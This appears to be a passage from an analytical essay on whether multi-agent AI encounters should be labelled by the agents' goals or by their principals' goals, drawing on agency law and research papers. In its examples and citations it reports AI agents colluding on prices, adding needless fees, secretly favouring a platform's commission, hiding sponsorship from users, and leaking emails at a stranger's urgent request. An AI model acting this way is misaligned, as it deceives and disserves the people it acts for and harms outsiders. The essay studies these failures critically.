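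Different tests also rank the same models differently. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four safety benchmarks and found no sign that the rankings agreed, with a score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). None of the four benchmarks concerned interactions between agents, so this isn't direct evidence about tests of cooperation, but it is a reason not to rely on a single test.

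The most serious objection to classifying by the agents is that Tom's and Maya's assistants cooperated very well over the desk, yet Tom got almost none of what he could have gained. A defender can answer that the label describes only the interaction, and that someone else should work out who lost money. That answer is consistent, but "successful cooperation" is still a poor description to give Tom.

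### The case for classifying by the principals

The main reason to classify by what Maya and Tom want is that they are the ones who miss the meeting or overpay for the desk. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) adds that an AI agent has no values of its own, only the objectives people programmed into it, which would be another reason to disregard the agent's side. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would dispute "programmed", since they cite evidence of preferences that developers never specified. But even if an assistant has developed an unintended preference for afternoon meetings, it doesn't follow that we should count that preference alongside Maya's.

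The law seems to support the same approach. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes US agency law, which governs people who act for others. The relationship forms when a principal shows that someone is to act for them, that person agrees, and the principal keeps a right of control. The principal then bears the consequences of what the agent does within the agent's authority, including mistakes and judgements the principal would not have made. If Tom had sent a human buyer with authority to spend up to £100, he would generally have to honour a purchase at £99.

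But agency law also covers the relationship between Tom and his buyer. The buyer would owe Tom loyalty, care, obedience and the disclosure of important facts, and would have to give up any profit from breaching those duties. In dealings between Maya and Tom, the purchase counts as Tom's, but a lawyer also needs to consider whether the buyer served Tom properly. The legal argument therefore supports using the principals' goals only for claims between the principals.

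It is also unclear how far the analogy extends to software. Cheong and colleagues think that AI agents are not legal agents in most current settings. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that both parties must consent to an agency relationship, and that language-model agents can't yet do so in the required sense. Principals can be liable for what their employees do at work, but usually not for what independent contractors do. They can also be liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. Some scholars would instead treat an agent's failure as a defective product, which shifts attention from the principal to the manufacturer.

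Classifying by the principals can also hide what the delegates did. The £99 desk is on Maya and Tom's frontier, so it does not count as a failure. The £70 sale to which the assistants added £20 in needless fees does count as one, but it is misclassified as conflict. It meets the definition because Maya and Tom have mixed motives and the outcome is off their frontier, yet neither wanted the fees and a mediator could not have helped them.

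Agents can also create disputes or agreements that no principal asked for. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this a "specification-execution gap". An employee usually knows without being told that the company doesn't rig auctions, but an AI agent may need to be told, and it faces no real consequences for breaking the rule. If Tom's and Priya's assistants agree on their own not to bid against each other, reporting that Tom and Priya colluded is misleading.

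Some principals don't know what they want. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, say an agent can get its principal's preferences wrong either because it misunderstands what the principal tells it or because the principal can't fully describe those preferences. They expect better models to reduce the first problem, while the second may persist. Their example is a home buyer who keeps choosing houses near parks without ever having named parks as a priority. If the buyer's agent argues with the seller's agent over a house with no park nearby, an observer can't tell from the buyer's stated wishes whether a deal would have been an improvement.

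In simple deals, a label needs much less than a complete ranking of the principals' preferences. To call Maya and Tom's empty calendar miscoordination, we only need to know that both prefer 10:00 to 15:00 and either time to no meeting. A home sale is almost as easy to classify if the seller cares only about price and speed. But this assumes that preferences stay fixed. Stocker and Lehr (2025) emphasise in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* that people and personalised AI systems influence each other. Suppose Maya's assistant gradually persuades her that mornings are bad for her. Its old preference for 15:00 would then match hers, but only because it had changed her mind, and she and Tom would really disagree about the time.

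### The case for reporting both

Predicting what the agents do requires the agent game, and judging the result requires the principal game, so one could report a label for each. The haggle would then be "conflict between the assistants, miscoordination between the people". Reporting both labels removes the ambiguity in Hammond and colleagues' "or" and lets everyone keep the definitions they already use.

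Classifying by both agents and principals is still not enough. The desk at £99 is a success at both levels, but Tom needs a different assistant. When neither assistant delivers, there is a conflict at both levels, and a different assistant wouldn't help. So the report also needs a judgement of whether each delegate was faithful and, if it wasn't, whether its principal intended that. The individual alignment score can't replace this judgement, because it was lower for the two countries' unarmed delegates than for the assistant that overpaid for Tom's desk.

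The main objection is that outsiders rarely have all this information. They may see the agents' messages and perhaps the instructions without knowing what the principals want, as in Anthropic's server experiment. Tom also has a good reason not to publish the most he would pay for a desk. Stocker and Lehr warn that we may not even know whom each agent represents.

Better records would help with part of this. Hammond and colleagues suggest IDs for agents, which could show who had deployed each one. Cheong and colleagues want records that would let an investigator work out who shaped an agent's behaviour and when, because current logs exist mainly for finding software faults. Neither measure would reveal Tom's preferences, though he could disclose them in confidence to an auditor after the sale, when Maya could no longer exploit them.

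Where information is missing, the accurate entry is "unknown". For the server experiment, the entry would be "conflict between the agents, users' interests unknown". The word "conflict" alone would suggest that the users had a dispute, which nobody checked.

A more practical objection is that people won't use a three-part label consistently, and that may be right. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort new risks into their categories in the same way, and nobody seems to have run such a test with paired labels. In a simple trial, several readers could label the same fifty encounters, with and without the principals' preferences, and the organisers could see where the readers disagreed.

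### Who counts as a principal

So far each delegate has had one obvious principal, but real assistants answer to several parties. Tom might use a shopping assistant inside a marketplace app. The app's owner (the *operator*) runs the assistant on a model from an AI company (the *provider*). Cheong and colleagues argue that because trainers, developers and users all shape what the agent does, it is unclear which of them is "the Principal" that agency law requires.

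Definitions of "principal" differ. Shahidi and colleagues count any stakeholder that deploys an agent. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating agents with different principals, counts whoever the agent acts for and is accountable to. *Relative Principals* also allows people whom the system merely affects, which is awkward for classifying collusion. If a firm's customers count as principals of its pricing agent, an agent that overcharges them is failing its own principals, and there are no outsiders for it to collude against.

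It seems best to define the principal as the party a delegate has been appointed to act for in a particular dealing, and to list separately the others who shape its goals. The person typing may not be the principal. When Tom complains to a shop's customer-service agent, he writes the messages, but the agent acts for the shop. An agent may also obey someone other than its principal. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that disclosed 124 emails with sensitive personal data after someone other than its owner presented the request as urgent. If we defined the principal by obedience, an agent that a stranger had taken over would count as faithful to the stranger.

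Stocker and Lehr call the others who benefit from an agent's choices "shadow principals", and an agent that quietly favours them a "double agent". Such favouritism is hard to notice. Suppose Tom values a desk at £100, the app takes 10% of every sale through it, and the assistant gives a pound of commission the same weight as a pound of Tom's savings.

| Desk | Tom saves | The app earns | Total for the assistant |
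|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's, through the app, £70 | £30 | £7 | 37 |
| An equally good one from another shop, £65 | £35 | £0 | 35 |

By buying Maya's desk, the assistant costs Tom £5. It still has reason to bargain Maya down, because each pound off the price saves Tom £1 and costs the app only 10p. The negotiation would therefore look loyal to Tom, and the problem would show only in a comparison with the desk the assistant passed over.

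This kind of steering already occurs in tests. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Wu and colleagues tested 23 language models. Most of them recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The models also concealed the sponsorship from users.

Under agency law, an agent may serve several principals if all of them give informed consent, and it may not take secret commissions. By this rule, if Tom knew about the 10% and accepted that it would influence the assistant, the assistant was serving two principals openly. If he didn't, the assistant was disloyal to him, even though he saved £30.

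An operator or provider can influence an agent without making it disloyal to its user. Cheong and colleagues warn that an agent with undivided loyalty to its user could be dangerous, since it would ignore the provider's safety limits whenever the user wanted it to. Such a limit rules out some actions, such as joining a ring of bidders, but doesn't change how the agent ranks the rest, as the app's commission does. For classification, limits therefore don't make the provider a second principal unless it chose them for its own profit. For example, a provider that blocked its agents from buying at rival shops would have the same effect on their choices as the commission.

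When one company's model acts for both sides, there are normally still two delegates, because each copy has its own instructions and its own person to serve. *MPAC* treats a session as having several principals if no single principal has authority over the others' agents, so nobody can simply decide a dispute. If three managers at one company tell their agents to use different programming languages, a common superior can choose one. Maya and Tom have no common superior. The provider could retrain both assistants, but that doesn't entitle it to decide the price of a desk.

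Sharing a model can still affect how agents interact. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents trained in the same way may collude more easily, or may fail in the same way at the same time. They also describe how an agent in a prisoner's dilemma with its copy could reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, so if it cooperates, the copy will too. Two copies that reasoned this way would deliver the bicycle and the money, which would benefit both Maya and Tom. Copies setting prices for rival firms could use the same reasoning to avoid undercutting each other, at their customers' expense.

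### Six cases compared

The table labels six encounters from earlier examples at each level, counting as principals only the parties that appointed a delegate. "Success" means that the parties at that level got at least close to their frontier. Collusion appears in the agents' column because the delegates are the ones cooperating, although their payoffs alone don't show that somebody else is worse off.

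| Case | By the agents | By the principals | Faithful? | What the agents' label misses | What the principals' label misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's assistant buys the desk for £99 | Success | Success | Maya's is, Tom's isn't | Tom gets £1 of a £60 gain | A loyal assistant would have paid less |
| Two assistants add £20 in fees to a £70 sale | Collusion | Conflict | Neither | The price itself was fair | Maya and Tom had no quarrel about the fees |
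| Two assistants haggle over a meeting | Conflict | Miscoordination | Neither, by mistake: Maya's prefers the wrong time, and Tom's prefers the right one but undervalues 15:00 | Both people want 10:00 | The assistants' stored preferences are out of date |
| Neither assistant delivers the bicycle or the money | Conflict | Conflict | Both | The dilemma is Maya and Tom's own | Better assistants wouldn't help |
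| Two unarmed delegates both demand the desert | Conflict | Success | Neither, on purpose | The clash harms neither country | With armies, it would have been a war |
| Four pricing agents keep prices high | Collusion | Success | To profit, at least | Whether the firms would approve | Customers pay more and have no delegate |

The two labels agree in only two of the six cases, and in one of those, the £99 desk, both give the same wrong impression. The cases were chosen to show differences, so they are not evidence of how often the labels differ in practice. If most delegates are nearly faithful, the labels will usually match, though less reliably when the principals share a goal, because small errors can spoil it.

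### Which label for which purpose

The agents' goals are the right basis for forecasting what delegates will do next, provided those goals are inferred from tests as well as instructions. Such forecasts hold only while the principals leave the delegates alone. Two cider agents that believe a crate costs £24 will keep bringing 12 crates each, but their owners may correct that belief by next month, since each owner would earn £28 more if they could agree to state the true cost. Longer-term forecasts therefore need the principals' goals too, at least where principals review their instructions.

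To assign responsibility, we need both labels and a judgement of whether the agent was faithful to its principal, because the remedy depends on where the agent's goals came from. Tom can fairly complain about the company that trained his assistant to close deals, but not about the assistant that withheld his payment for the bicycle, because it did what he would have done.

Even with this information, possibly neither the developer nor the user is liable for a harm that neither intended nor should have expected, as Hammond and colleagues point out. They add that courts have decided few cases about what people should expect from AI agents. Where several agents contributed to a harm, they suggest joint and several liability, under which the victim can recover the whole loss from any one of the responsible parties. Gabison and Xian point out that when one agent directs others, holding only the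 directing agent's supplier liable gives the other suppliers no reason to improve their agents.

The fees on the £70 sale show why evidence matters as well as the label. Maya and Tom could prove that they each lost £10, but not which company's design led the assistants to choose the paid service. Cheong and colleagues propose shifting the burden of proof in such cases to the party that holds the evidence. Each company would then have to show that its assistant had a legitimate reason for choosing the service.

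The principals' payoffs matter most for judging how people fared, but they leave out everyone without a delegate. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. The assistant is faithful and its user is better off. It hasn't dealt with any other agent, so there is no interaction between delegates to classify, yet other people can't get a table. If everyone's assistant did the same, the restaurants would fill up with bookings that most users meant to cancel, and the users would be worse off too. Both the agents and their users would then be in conflict, but people without assistants would have been losing tables from the start.
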